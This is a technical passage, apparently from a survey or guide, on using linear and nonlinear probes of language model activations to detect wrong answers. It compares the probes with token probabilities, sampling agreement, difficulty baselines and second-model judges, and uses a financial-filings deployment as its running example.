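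These counts come from data with many errors. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues chose questions of medium difficulty so that right and wrong answers would both be common, and Kale capped each at 65% of the sample. A deployer's main constraint is usually the number of wrong answers it has. The filings deployer has 100 errors among its 500 development answers, which is enough to start with. If its model were wrong only 2% of the time, the deployer would have to grade 5,000 answers to find 100 errors.

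The deployer could find errors faster by grading only the answers with low stated confidence, but the probe's training data would then include few errors stated with high confidence, which are the ones the deployer most wants the probe to catch.

A deployer can also train a probe on graded answers from another model, after running them through its own model to get activations. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained a probe for one model on text written by another. Its AUROC was within 0.02 of the AUROC of a probe trained on the model's own text. This worked for invented names and dates, but may work less well for calculation errors, which can differ more between models.

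### Linear and nonlinear probes

A nonlinear probe can detect combinations that a weighted sum would miss, such as two activations that signal an error only when both are high, but it has more parameters to fit. Kale trained several types of probe on 600 answers. On factual questions, with probes applied after the answer, logistic regression had an expected calibration error of 0.10, compared with 0.33 for a small neural network. Kale did not tune the networks and compared only calibration, so the networks may have ranked answers better than these figures suggest.

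Other results favour nonlinear probes. Subramani and colleagues found random forests slightly better than logistic regression in early trials. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that neural-network probes detect invented content in individual tokens significantly better than linear probes do.

Obeso and colleagues also trained a linear probe together with LoRA adapters, which are small additions to the model. For Llama 3.3 70B, this raised AUROC on long texts from 0.87 to 0.90. Unlike an ordinary probe, the adapters can change what the model writes, so the researchers added a penalty for departing from the original model's token probabilities. In Llama 3.1 8B, the penalty kept these changes very small, and AUROC was still 0.89.

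Logistic regression is the sensible default for a deployer with a few hundred labels. With several thousand, the deployer can easily try a random forest on the same saved activations and keep it if it does clearly better in cross-validation.

### Turning the score into a decision

The probability from logistic regression is correct only if errors are as common in use as in the training data. Half of the eight answers in the two-dimensional example were wrong. If only 20% of answers are wrong in use, the odds of an error are 0.2/0.8, a quarter of the even odds in training, so the deployer should divide the odds in each score by four. The new answer's 78% then becomes 47%, but the ranking of the answers stays the same.

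Isotonic regression, also used for stated confidence, can correct other miscalibration. Platt scaling can too, by fitting an S-shaped curve that maps old scores to observed frequencies. Subramani and colleagues applied such methods to their own probes' scores, which generally reduced calibration error without making the scores less useful.

To measure usefulness, they propose EURO, short for "expected utility renormalized by the oracle". It depends on a risk level u between 0 and 1, and the deployer accepts an answer only if its estimated probability of being right is above u:

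EURO(u) = [(1 − u) × right answers accepted + u × wrong answers rejected] / [(1 − u) × all right answers + u × all wrong answers]

A perfect score (the "oracle") has a EURO of 1. Suppose rejecting a wrong answer about the filings is worth four times as much as accepting a right one, so u is 4/5, or 0.8. If the probe leads the deployer to accept 700 of the 800 right answers and reject 120 of the 200 wrong ones, EURO is (0.2 × 700 + 0.8 × 120)/(0.2 × 800 + 0.8 × 200), or about 0.74. Accepting every answer or rejecting every answer would give 0.5.

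Averaging EURO over all values of u gives a single figure, but an uninformative score can still do well on it. For example, if a model is right half the time, always estimating 50% gets 0.75. A deployer that knows how bad each kind of mistake would be should look at EURO for the matching u instead.

Subramani and colleagues trained random forests on activations averaged over the answer, with the probability of the whole output as an extra input. Compared with recalibrating that probability alone, this raised average EURO from 0.78 to 0.87 on calls to software tools and from 0.79 to 0.83 on multiple-choice exam questions, but made almost no difference on summaries of scientific papers. The study did not compare the method with stated confidence or sampling agreement.

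### Probes that predict disagreement

Kossen and colleagues trained probes without any correct answers. Their target was semantic entropy, a measure of how much repeated answers differ in meaning. They sampled ten answers to a question, grouped those that implied each other, and computed

H = −Σₖ qₖ log qₖ

where qₖ is the share of answers in group k. If seven answers to the growth question are 10%, two are 9.1% and one is 5%, H is 0.80. If all ten agree, H is 0. The researchers sorted questions into high and low entropy and trained a logistic regression to predict the group from the activations of a single answer. The deployer pays for the repeated answers only in training, and *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) has since cut the number needed to estimate semantic entropy by 41% on average.

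These probes found wrong answers about as well as probes trained on correctness when tested on the kinds of questions used in training. On new kinds of questions, their AUROC was 2 to 10 points higher than that of the correctness probes, but still lower than that of sampling itself. This may be because a model's uncertainty is easier to read from its activations than the truth of its answers, which depends on facts outside the model. Probes trained on correctness may also learn which topics in the training data are hard, which doesn't help on new kinds of questions.

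The researchers also checked that the probe responds to more than the question. When they added a passage containing the answer, Llama 2 7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates also fell, although its training data included no such passages.

This method's weakness is its labels. If all ten sampled answers are 9.1%, the question is labeled low entropy and the probe learns to treat it as safe, even if 9.1% is wrong. A deployer with graded answers should use those as labels instead, at least for questions similar to the graded ones.

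### Flagging invented names in long texts

A single score is of little use for a three-page report in which most statements are right. Obeso and colleagues instead scored each token separately, using the same formula as above. They had models write long answers full of names, dates and citations. Claude Sonnet 4 then searched the web for each one and labelled it as supported or not, and each token got the label of the name, date or citation it belonged to.

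Often only part of a phrase labelled as invented is wrong, such as the last digits in "born in 2002", so the researchers trained the probe partly on the highest token score in each phrase. The probe learns to give at least one token a high score in an invented phrase and every token a low score in a supported one. When the probe is in use, the score for a name or date is also the highest score among its tokens.

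For Llama 3.3 70B, the linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.87 on these phrases, against 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy adapted to long texts. The probe caught 65% of the invented phrases at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the supported ones. Its advantage was less consistent on short answers. For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia, the entropy of the token probabilities did slightly better than the linear probe (0.94 against 0.92).

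A probe's training texts should match the length of the texts it will monitor. Probes trained only on short answers trailed by about 0.10 in AUROC on long texts, while those trained on long texts lost less than 0.05 on short answers.

Obeso and colleagues do not consider their probes ready for production. When they stopped the model from answering whenever a token's score was too high, reducing errors meaningfully also eliminated about half of the correct answers. The labels also target things that do not exist, but in many errors the model combines real things incorrectly. In the filings example, 420 million dollars is a real revenue figure even when the model assigns it to the wrong year.

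### Labels that mislead a probe

Obeso and colleagues tested their automatic labels by planting 904 errors in passages from Wikipedia. The labelling system found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged names and dates. If 10% of the items in a text are invented, a system with these error rates would label about 22% of the items as invented, and nearly two-thirds of those labels would be wrong.

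Random mistakes like these weaken a probe and make it look worse than it is. Suppose an automatic grader finds 160 of the 200 wrong filings answers but marks 40 of the 800 right ones as wrong. A perfect probe would have an AUROC of only 0.875 when measured against these grades.

Systematic grading mistakes are more dangerous than random ones because they can make a probe look better than it is. If the grader rejects right answers in an unexpected format, as Sánchez's sometimes did, the probe can learn to detect the format, and it will score well on test answers marked by the same grader. If the grader confuses fiscal years as the model does, it will mark those wrong answers correct, and the probe will learn to do the same. A person should therefore check a sample of the grades, and ideally every grade in the test half.

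The definition of "wrong" can cause similar problems. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer, and these replies received some of the lowest scores for expected correctness. Counting them as wrong probably raised the probe's AUROC, although a deployer can recognise such replies without a probe. Subramani and colleagues called a summary correct if its wording overlapped enough with a reference summary, so a good summary in different words could count as wrong. This may be one reason activations helped so little on that task.

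A probe can sometimes predict the label from the type of question alone. Kossen and colleagues found that probes on even the early layers of Llama 2 7B predicted semantic entropy very well on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. They think the probes were mostly recognising yes–no questions, which have low entropy because there are few possible answers. A deployer can detect such shortcuts by testing the probe within each question type, as it did for stated confidence.

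For a probe that reads only the question, even an accurate grade is a noisy training label, because the model might have answered differently on another try. Yang and colleagues measured how well a single grade predicts a model's success rate over many attempts. For Qwen3-8B on competition maths problems, the single grade had a mean squared error of 0.054. A probe that read only the question and was trained on success rates over repeated attempts did slightly better, at 0.047. A deployer can reduce this noise by grading several answers to each question. A probe that reads the finished answer doesn't have this problem, because the grade is for that answer.

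A deployer with too few errors to train on could create more by changing figures in correct answers, but a probe trained on these planted errors could miss the model's own mistakes. The model would often assign a low probability to the changed figure, so the probe could learn to detect surprising text. The model's own mistakes are figures it considered probable enough to generate.

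## Testing whether the probe adds to cheaper signals

A probe can rank wrong answers well and still be useless to a deployer, because it may flag the same answers that token probabilities or stated confidence already flag. The filings deployer therefore needs to know how much adding the probe's score to its existing signals improves its ranking of errors.

### Measuring the gain

Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, define the gain as

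gain = AUROC(cheaper signals and probe) − AUROC(cheaper signals alone)

with both figures computed on the same answers. They measured it for Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on two cybersecurity tasks. In one, the model read a description of an attack technique or software weakness and had to recall its identifier in a public catalogue. In the other, it answered multiple-choice questions.

The researchers' baseline combined five sources: which answer the model gave, the answer's form (such as its length), its text, the prompt, and a group of signals that included token probabilities and sampling agreement. A separate logistic regression turned each source into a score, and a final regression combined the five scores. To add the probe, they included its score as a sixth input to the final regression.

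| Model and task | Cheaper signals | Probe alone | Both | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, identifiers | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Llama, identifiers | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 |

The probe appears to perform best on identifiers, but it adds almost nothing there. For Qwen, the identifier the model wrote is enough on its own to predict errors with an AUROC of 0.983. That score is this high partly because an identifier counted as wrong only if it did not exist, so a real identifier for the wrong weakness counted as correct.

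The cheaper signals left little room for improvement on that task. The gains are more alike when measured as a share of the remaining distance to a perfect AUROC. They were 14% for both models on identifiers and 16% for Qwen on multiple choice. Llama's gain on multiple choice was 24%, but the baseline included only the text of the option Llama chose, not the explanation it usually gave. When the researchers added the explanation to the baseline, the gain fell from 0.060 to 0.039, which was 17% of the remaining distance.

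The baseline should contain the signals the deployer would use. When Li and colleagues left out token probabilities and sampling agreement, the probe's gain rose but the combined score fell. A deployer that can't sample several answers to each question may therefore gain more from a probe than these figures suggest. However, the multiple-choice baseline left out stated confidence, and including it might have reduced the gain further.

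Kirin describes two mistakes that can spoil this kind of test. In earlier work, Kirin built several training rows from each question and split the rows at random, so the probe was tested on questions it had been trained on. All answers to a question need to be on the same side of the split. Kirin also compressed activations and baseline features together before fitting the combined probe. With 24,576 activation values and a few baseline features, the compression gave the baseline almost no weight, and the combined probe scored the same as a probe on the activations alone. Fitting the probe separately and adding only its score to the baseline features, as Li and colleagues did, avoids this.

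Detecting a small gain requires many graded answers. With about 1,750 multiple-choice questions, the margins of error on the gains were between ±0.010 and ±0.015. With the filings deployer's 500 test answers, the margins would be roughly twice as wide, so the deployer could not tell a gain of 0.02 from no gain.

### Controlling for output confidence

A probe may simply detect how sure the model is of its next token, which the token probabilities already show. A partial rank correlation tests for this. It measures how closely the probe's score still follows the errors after one removes what both share with output confidence. If P is the probe's score, E is the error and D is the model's doubt according to its token probabilities, then

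ρ(P, E given D) = [ρ(P, E) − ρ(P, D) × ρ(E, D)] / √{[1 − ρ(P, D)²] × [1 − ρ(E, D)²]}

where ρ(P, E) is the ordinary rank correlation between P and E, and so on. Suppose the probe has a correlation of 0.5 with the errors, and both have a correlation of 0.6 with doubt. The partial correlation is (0.5 − 0.36)/0.64, or 0.22, so doubt accounts for more than half of the probe's apparent success. With several controls, one predicts the ranks of P and E from the controls and correlates what is left over.

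Researchers tested this control on open models from six families. They trained linear probes on activations from Wikipedia text and measured error by each token's loss, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. They controlled for the highest probability the model gave to any token and for the size of the activation vector. Across 14 models, these controls removed an average of 60.3% of the correlation between probe and loss, with a range of 44 to 76%.

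How much remains depends heavily on the model. The last column of the table also controls for the loss predicted by a small network from the last layer's vector, which the model uses to compute its token probabilities.

| Model | Partial correlation | With the last-layer control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 0.313 | 0.156 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.255 | 0.137 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.286 | 0.120 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.091 | 0.031 |
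| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.093 | −0.002 |

The signal remains in all the Qwen 2.5 models tested, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, but nearly disappears in the two larger Llama models. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same number of layers, attention heads and values per vector, so the difference between them probably comes from training.

Even where the signal remains after the standard controls, better output-side controls shrink it further. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the correlation fell from 0.650 to 0.240 with the standard controls, and to 0.103 when the researchers also controlled for entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens. A deployer with access to token probabilities can calculate entropy with very little computation.

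The researchers looked for a cause in Pythia, a family of models that share training text and procedure but differ in size and shape. Three training runs with 24 layers and 16 attention heads ended with partial correlations near 0.10, while six runs with other shapes ended between 0.21 and 0.38. The researchers also examined saved checkpoints. Pythia 1.4B, one of the three, had a partial correlation of 0.314 after 1,000 training steps and 0.106 after 143,000, although its predictions had improved greatly. Pythia 1B's correlation fell to 0.134 partway through training but recovered to 0.246. The researchers conclude that training erased the signal in Pythia 1.4B but preserved it in Pythia 1B.

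The checkpoint results complicate this conclusion. At step 64,000, Pythia 1.4B was back at 0.214, just above the 0.21 that the researchers call healthy. If training had stopped there, both models would have passed. Depth and number of heads also change together in the three weak runs, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

A deployer should not rule out a model because of these figures. In the test by Li and colleagues, the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B gained more from a probe than Qwen2.5 7B did, even though Llama is the family in which the signal nearly vanished. Predicting the loss on the next word of a Wikipedia article is evidently a different task from predicting wrong answers, so a deployer has to test its own model on its own questions.

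### Counting the errors that only the probe catches

The same experiments led to the claim that, at a flag rate of 20%, errors that the probe catches and a confidence monitor misses make up about one in eight of all errors. This share was between 10.9% and 13.4% in seven of the nine combinations of three models and three question-answering benchmarks.

Any second ranking will catch some errors that the first one misses, even if it is random. Suppose a confidence monitor flags 200 of the 1,000 filings answers and catches 80 of the 200 errors. A program that flags 200 answers at random will catch about 40 errors, including about 24 that the confidence monitor missed, which is 12% of all errors.

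The researchers calculated that an independent random ranker would reach 13.0% for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. The probe reached 14.9%, so the activations contributed only 1.9 points. The test also used an unusual definition of "error", which covered any token with a loss above the median. Half of all tokens therefore counted as errors, including many where the model had given a higher probability to a different but reasonable word.

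In the question-answering tests, where an error was a wrong answer, the researchers did not calculate how many errors a random ranker would catch. One can estimate this for Qwen 2.5 7B, which got 40% of its medical exam questions wrong. If the confidence monitor flagged 20% of answers, it would catch 20% of the errors if it were no better than chance, and 50% if all its flags were correct. A random ranker that flagged 20% of the remaining answers would then catch a further 16% of all errors in the first case and 10% in the second. The probe caught a further 13.4%, near the middle of this range.

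The claim therefore does not show that the probe would help a deployer. The partial correlations are better evidence that some models contain a signal beyond output confidence, but they don't measure how many errors the probe would catch. The probe was also at a disadvantage in the test because the researchers had trained it on Wikipedia text rather than graded answers. To find out what its own probe adds, a deployer should compare the two monitors together against the confidence monitor alone, with the same total number of flags.

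### How a weak baseline can reverse a conclusion

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) originally argued in *Correctness Is a Direction* that a model's activations contain far more information about correctness than its output does. Using 50 multiple-choice questions, they averaged the difference between the activations for right and wrong answers, then scored each option of a new question by how far its activations lay along the resulting direction. This method raised the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 7B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 48% to 80%.

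The 48% came from a baseline that scored each option by the average log-probability of its words, which puts a right answer at a disadvantage if its wording is unusual. People normally give a chat model a multiple-choice question by listing the options with letters and asking it to pick one. The newer version of the paper, "Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not", compares the direction with baselines that use this format. The best of them beat the direction except on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions.

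The stronger baseline seems to explain the reversal. The model would express much of the seemingly hidden knowledge when asked in the usual way. The exception would be more convincing with a text-only control, because 50 examples may be enough to learn how TruthfulQA words its right answers.

In the original version, the direction had already failed to improve accuracy when used to choose among a model's own answers. The researchers had the model write five answers to each trivia question and used the direction to choose one. Accuracy was 35.3%, slightly below the 36.0% from taking the model's default answer. A perfect choice among the five would have given 46.7%. They suggest that the direction failed because the model's own answers had a different format from the exam options.

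Similar doubts apply to studies that train probes on made-up true and false sentences. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) argue that such data are unrealistic, which limits how far the results apply to text a model writes itself. They built a harder test from more plausible true and false statements. The limits of made-up data are another reason to test the probe on the deployed model's own answers.

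### Controlling for question difficulty

Much of a probe's AUROC may come from recognising hard questions. If a few simple facts about the question predict errors as well as the probe does, the deployer doesn't need activations to predict them.

Kirin measured this on 1,164 logic puzzles, the second of the two sets described earlier. Token probabilities alone had an AUROC of 0.530, and adding the probe on the first 48 tokens of reasoning raised it by 0.153, to 0.683. Kirin then added six features of each puzzle to the baseline: the length of the prompt, the number of proof steps, the numbers of variables, facts and rules, and which option was correct. These raised the baseline to 0.681 without the probe, almost the same as with the probe before. Adding the probe to this new baseline raised AUROC by only 0.053, with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.109.

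Accounting for question difficulty removed most of the probe's advantage across questions. It is harder to say how much of the probe's signal reflected difficulty. Kirin makes no claim about this, partly because the method of combining the scores also changed between the two comparisons.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result. Its baselines used features of the prompt, including the question's category. The share of right answers ranged from 62% in the easiest category to 20% in the hardest. A probe on the hidden state was at most 3 percentage points more accurate than the best baseline at predicting correctness, and among obscure items it was 2.5 points less accurate. The differences between the probe and the baseline were all small enough to be noise.

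A deployer can build a difficulty baseline from features it can count. Prompt length, which Di Cicco used for programming tasks, is easy to include. For the filings questions, the deployer could add the number of figures the answer depends on, the number of fiscal years in the source text, and whether the question requires a calculation.

### Classifiers that read only the text

Simple counts may miss difficulty that shows in a question's wording. A text-only classifier, given the same question and the same part of the answer as the probe, can detect it. One such classifier beat most of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' probes on trivia, and Ghosh and colleagues found that a classifier that only counted words matched early probes in 9 of 11 comparisons on factual retrieval.

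A deployer that compares the probe with only one text classifier could easily conclude that the probe is indispensable or that it is redundant, depending on the classifier. On the first set of puzzles, Kirin measured an AUROC of 0.758 for the probe, 0.641 for a classifier that used weighted word counts, 0.552 for a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 1.5B, and 0.770 for a fine-tuned DeBERTa, an older kind of language model designed for classifying text. But when Kirin graded each answer by the first conclusion it stated instead of the last, DeBERTa fell to 0.523, while the probe reached 0.777.

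If a text reader matches the probe, the deployer can get the same information without access to activations. The probe can still be useful, because the text reader has to process every question and answer itself.

### Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question

Difficulty baselines control only for the aspects of difficulty that someone thought to measure. A stricter control is to sample several answers to each question, pair each right answer with each wrong answer to the same question, and count how often the probe gives the wrong one the higher suspicion score. Because both answers in a pair are to the same question, its difficulty cannot help the probe distinguish them.

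Kirin's probe correctly ordered 74% of 73 such pairs in the second set of puzzles, as reported earlier. Token probabilities and facts about the question ordered only 52% of them correctly. But the reader based on word counts ordered 75% correctly, so much of what the probe detected was also in the text.

Further checks on a larger set of 237 pairs suggest that both were detecting the model rushing to a conclusion. In 78% of the pairs, the model reached its conclusion sooner in the wrong answer than in the right one. The probe was right on 76% of these pairs but on only 52% of the others. It may have picked up early signs that the model was about to rush.

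This result has not been replicated elsewhere so far. The probe ordered 53% of pairs correctly on school maths problems, and 57% on the logic puzzles with a related model. Both figures are compatible with chance.

A deployer that routinely samples several answers can also use their agreement as a signal. Kirin gave a baseline the agreement among four finished answers, along with their length, token probabilities and the facts about the question. Adding the early probe to this baseline made no measurable difference to decisions about which answers to accept. When all the other samples agreed with an answer, the probe still had an AUROC of 0.69, although this rests on only 36 errors in 1,855 answers. The probe's clearest advantage is that its score is available before the samples are finished.

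### Shuffling the labels

A shuffled-label control checks the test for faults. The deployer shuffles the grades among the training answers, retrains the probe and measures its AUROC against the real grades of the test answers. The AUROC should be close to 0.5 because the shuffled grades contain no information. A clearly higher value suggests a fault, such as copies of test answers in the training data.

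In the experiments on Wikipedia text, ten GPT-2 probes trained on shuffled labels had an average partial correlation of 0.014, compared with 0.292 for the real probe. The check is still worth making because probes trained on shuffled labels can score above chance. In a separate task, Kirin trained probes to pick the best of several candidate answers, where a random choice would be right 28% of the time. Probes trained on shuffled labels were right 33 to 42% of the time, and Kirin has not found out why. One real probe was right 40% of the time, which is 12 points above chance but only 6 points above its shuffled counterpart.

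The deployer can also shuffle grades only within each type of question. If 30% of calculation questions and 10% of lookup questions have wrong answers, the shuffle keeps those rates but removes any other link between answers and grades. A probe trained on the shuffled data can still learn which type is harder, and its AUROC shows how well question type alone predicts errors. The real probe's AUROC should clearly exceed the range of AUROCs from 20 or more such shuffles.

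### Whether another model can predict the errors as well

Philosophers say people have privileged access to their own minds if they can know things about them that no observer could find out. The corresponding question for language models is whether a model's activations contain information about its errors that another model couldn't get from the same text.

Some researchers doubt that probes add to simpler signals. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Xiao and colleagues (2025) proposed a "generalized correctness model", a predictor trained on the past answers of several language models. It did about as well as probes built for one model, so Xiao and colleagues concluded that models have little privileged knowledge of their own correctness. Seo and colleagues (2025) found that superficial patterns in the questions explained much of the reported accuracy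 of probes.

Ashuach and colleagues tested the claim with Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on three sets of factual questions and two of maths problems. To predict Qwen's errors, for example, they trained one probe on Qwen's activations and another on Llama's, both taken from the question alone and labelled by whether Qwen answered correctly. On the full test sets, probes trained on another model's activations usually predicted a model's errors about as well as probes trained on its own.

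They suspected this was because different models tend to fail on the same questions. Pairs of the three models agreed, meaning both were right or both were wrong, on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems. This much agreement is enough to make an outside probe look good. Suppose two models each answer 60% of questions correctly and agree on 80%. A probe that perfectly recognised the second model's errors, and had no other information about the first, would predict the first model's errors with an AUROC of 0.79.

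The researchers therefore trained the probes on all the questions but tested them only where the two models disagreed. On factual questions, the model's own activations now had a consistent advantage of about 5%. This advantage appeared in the early to middle layers and grew with depth, which fits the idea that each model retrieves facts from its own memory. On maths problems, they had no advantage in any layer.

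Even on factual questions, the probe's advantage may come from detecting whether the model recalls something, not whether what it recalls is true. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue that activations mainly reflect recall. When a model gives a wrong answer from recalled knowledge, its activations look much like those behind a right answer, and standard detectors fail. Answers invented without recall form separate clusters that are easier to detect. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* gives a reason to expect this. A model's activations must contain its decision to refuse a question, because the model makes that decision, but they need not represent whether an answer is correct, which also depends on the world.

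These findings are compatible. A model's activations can contain information that no other model has, such as whether a search of memory succeeded, and this information can help predict some errors but not others. How useful it is depends on how often the deployer's model answers from memory. The filings model works from a document it is given, and many of its errors are mistakes of calculation or selection. Its tasks are probably closer to the maths problems, where another model's activations worked just as well, although a probe that reads the finished answer might still find information that is not in the question alone.

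### What this means for closed models

If another model can predict errors about as well, lacking access to a closed model's activations matters less than it first appears. A deployer can run an open model on each question and the closed model's answer, then train a probe on the open model's activations using grades of those answers. It could also fine-tune a small text classifier on the same data. Either method requires graded answers but no cooperation from the provider.

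The evidence for this comes from open models of similar ability, and it may not carry over to a much stronger closed model. Suppose the closed model gets 50 of 1,000 questions wrong and the open model gets 250 wrong, including 40 of the same 50. A probe that flagged exactly the questions the open model gets wrong would catch 80% of the closed model's errors, but 210 of its 250 flags would be false alarms. Training the probe on grades of the closed model's answers can remove some of these false alarms, if something in the text distinguishes the questions that only the open model gets wrong.

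A second model can also judge the answer directly. It can look up the revenue figures in the filing, work out the growth rate and compare the result with the first model's 9.1%. This takes at least one more model pass per answer, and much more computation if the judge reasons at length. A strong judge may justify the extra computation, as GPT-4's lead over Azaria and Mitchell's classifier suggests. A judge about as capable as the first model is less promising, because it is likely to get many of the same questions wrong. If the deployer plans to use a judge, it should include the judge's score in the baseline and test it on the same graded answers as the probe.

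## Which errors each signal catches and misses

An AUROC averages over every kind of error in a test set, so two monitors with the same AUROC can miss different mistakes. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) points out that most papers on false statements by language models report a single error rate. The paper separates errors that a model makes consistently from errors that depend on the wording of the prompt.

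### Confident errors in financial answers

Wang's experiments are the closest to the filings example. Three models answered about 6,100 questions from FinQA, a benchmark that pairs each question with an excerpt from a real company filing. Wang called an answer confident if eight further samples all agreed with it.

The share of errors made with confidence depends heavily on the model. For Qwen3-8B, 19% of all answers were confident and wrong, while 11% were unsure and wrong, so nearly two-thirds of its errors would pass a check based on sampling agreement. Confident errors made up 44% of Gemma 2 9B's errors and only about one in eight of Llama 3.1 8B's. A deployer using a model like Llama could catch most errors by sampling, if generating eight extra answers to each question is practical.

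The table gives the AUROCs for the confident answers alone.

| Model | Best single output-side signal | Output-side signals combined | Probe before the answer | Probe on the answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.615 | 0.646 | 0.727 | 0.766 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.550 | 0.540 | 0.699 | 0.701 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.624 | 0.646 | 0.715 | 0.755 |

The output-side signals were P(True) and three scores based on token probabilities. Wang did not test confidence stated as a percentage. The combined score came from a classifier trained on the same graded answers as the probe, so extra training can't explain the probe's lead.

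The probe's results look less impressive next to a control. Wang trained the same kind of probe on a copy of Qwen3-8B with random weights, and it reached an AUROC of 0.625 on a pilot set of 800 questions. Even a random network's activations reflect some features of the text, such as its length and vocabulary. A probe that reads activations from before the answer also achieves most of the full probe's performance, so much of what the full probe detects must come from the question and the excerpt. Wang did not test a classifier that reads the text, which might have picked up some of the same information.

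When the samples disagreed on an answer, the probe's lead over the best single signal shrank to 0.05 or 0.06. On TAT-QA, a benchmark with shorter questions about financial tables, the combined output-side signals beat the probe on such answers for all three models. The probe scored higher on confident TAT-QA answers, but each model had only 44 to 74 errors among them, and for two of the three models the difference could be due to chance.

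Wang also sorted the confident FinQA errors by type, using the benchmark's worked calculations. In the filings example, the answer of 9.1% is a computation error, because the working includes both figures the right calculation needs, 420 and 462. The answer of 5% is a selection error, because 462 is missing from the working. The ranges in the table cover the models with enough errors of each type to measure.

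| Type of error | Share of confident errors | Output-side signals combined | Probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computation | 38–53% | 0.50–0.56 | 0.70–0.74 |
| Selection | 27–38% | 0.57–0.69 | 0.66–0.76 |
| Wrong sign | 11–12% | 0.47–0.61 | 0.74–0.81 |
| Wrong scale | 3–4% | 0.68–0.73 | 0.72–0.73 |
| No figure given | 4–10% | 0.84–0.96 | 0.83–0.98 |

The probe helps most with computation and sign errors, where the output-side signals are nearly useless. Its advantage is smaller for selection errors, possibly because a table offers several plausible figures and the model spreads its probability over them, which token probabilities can show. A deployer can catch some of these error types without either signal. A short program can check that growth is positive when the later figure is larger, and anyone can see that an answer contains no figure.

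If reviewers check the 20% of answers that the probe ranks as most suspect, they catch 45% of Qwen's errors, 44% of Gemma's and 38% of Llama's. With the combined output-side signals, they catch 38% for each model. Among confident errors alone, the probe catches 40% for Qwen, 33% for Gemma and 26% for Llama, while the output-side signals catch 25%, 22% and 11%. The probe is clearly better at catching confident errors, but reviewers using it would still miss most of them.

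### Errors a model repeats every time

General-knowledge questions show a similar pattern. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) define a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that keeps the same meaning across 15 further samples. Among Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models with 1 to 70 billion, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors as smaller models, or slightly more. If this trend continues in stronger models, checking whether samples agree will miss a growing share of errors.

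The researchers then built two test sets for each of four models. The wrong answers in one set all varied between samples, and those in the other were all self-consistent. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the four models and two subjects, trivia and school science.

| Signal | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
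| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe trained on the same subject | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe trained on the other subject | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

Sampling agreement could hardly have done better than chance on self-consistent errors, because the researchers selected those errors for complete agreement. The probe also loses accuracy on these errors, but it remains clearly better than token probabilities. P(True) comes fairly close to the probe on trivia for some models.

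A second model can help further. Llama 3.1 70B repeated only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors, presumably in part because it is much larger and makes fewer errors. The researchers ran each answer through a second model, trained a probe on that model's activations, and took a weighted average of the two probes' scores. On science questions, this raised the AUROC for detecting Llama 3.1 8B's self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87.

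If the second model is strong enough, the first model's activations may be unnecessary. When Qwen2.5-72B read Qwen2.5-7B's science answers, a probe on the larger model scored 0.87 alone, compared with 0.83 for one on the smaller model, and the best weighting of the two gave no weight to the smaller model's probe. But a deployer that can run a 72-billion-parameter model might prefer to use it to answer the questions.

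### Misconceptions and false associations

A model that has learned a popular misconception will probably repeat it with high confidence. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this with TruthfulQA. For the four models they compared in detail, probes had AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.94, compared with 0.44 to 0.64 for P(True), token entropy and semantic entropy.

The probe's advantage over P(True) was limited to misconceptions. The probe is a simple one that compares each activation with the averages for right and wrong answers. On science, common-sense and fact-checking questions, Qwen2-7B's P(True) reached an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.95, about the same as the probe's 0.91 to 0.97. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, P(True) scored 0.48 and the probe 0.93. A probe trained only on TruthfulQA did poorly on the other three sets, with an average AUROC of 0.39 to 0.66,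 depending on the model.

It is unclear why activations would reveal an error that the model's output presents as true. The training text may have contained both the misconception and corrections of it, so the model learned to recognise the claim as a common myth. Alternatively, the probe may be detecting how TruthfulQA's wrong answers are written. The researchers showed that length alone predicts almost nothing (0.54) and that the probe still works on new paraphrases of the answers. But paraphrasing doesn't stop an answer from sounding like a myth, so testing a classifier that reads only the text would be a useful further check.

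More importantly, people wrote the answers that the researchers gave the models. The results therefore show that activations can distinguish right from wrong among answers a model reads. A deployer needs to distinguish right from wrong among answers the model generates itself, and the evidence that activations can do this is less favourable.

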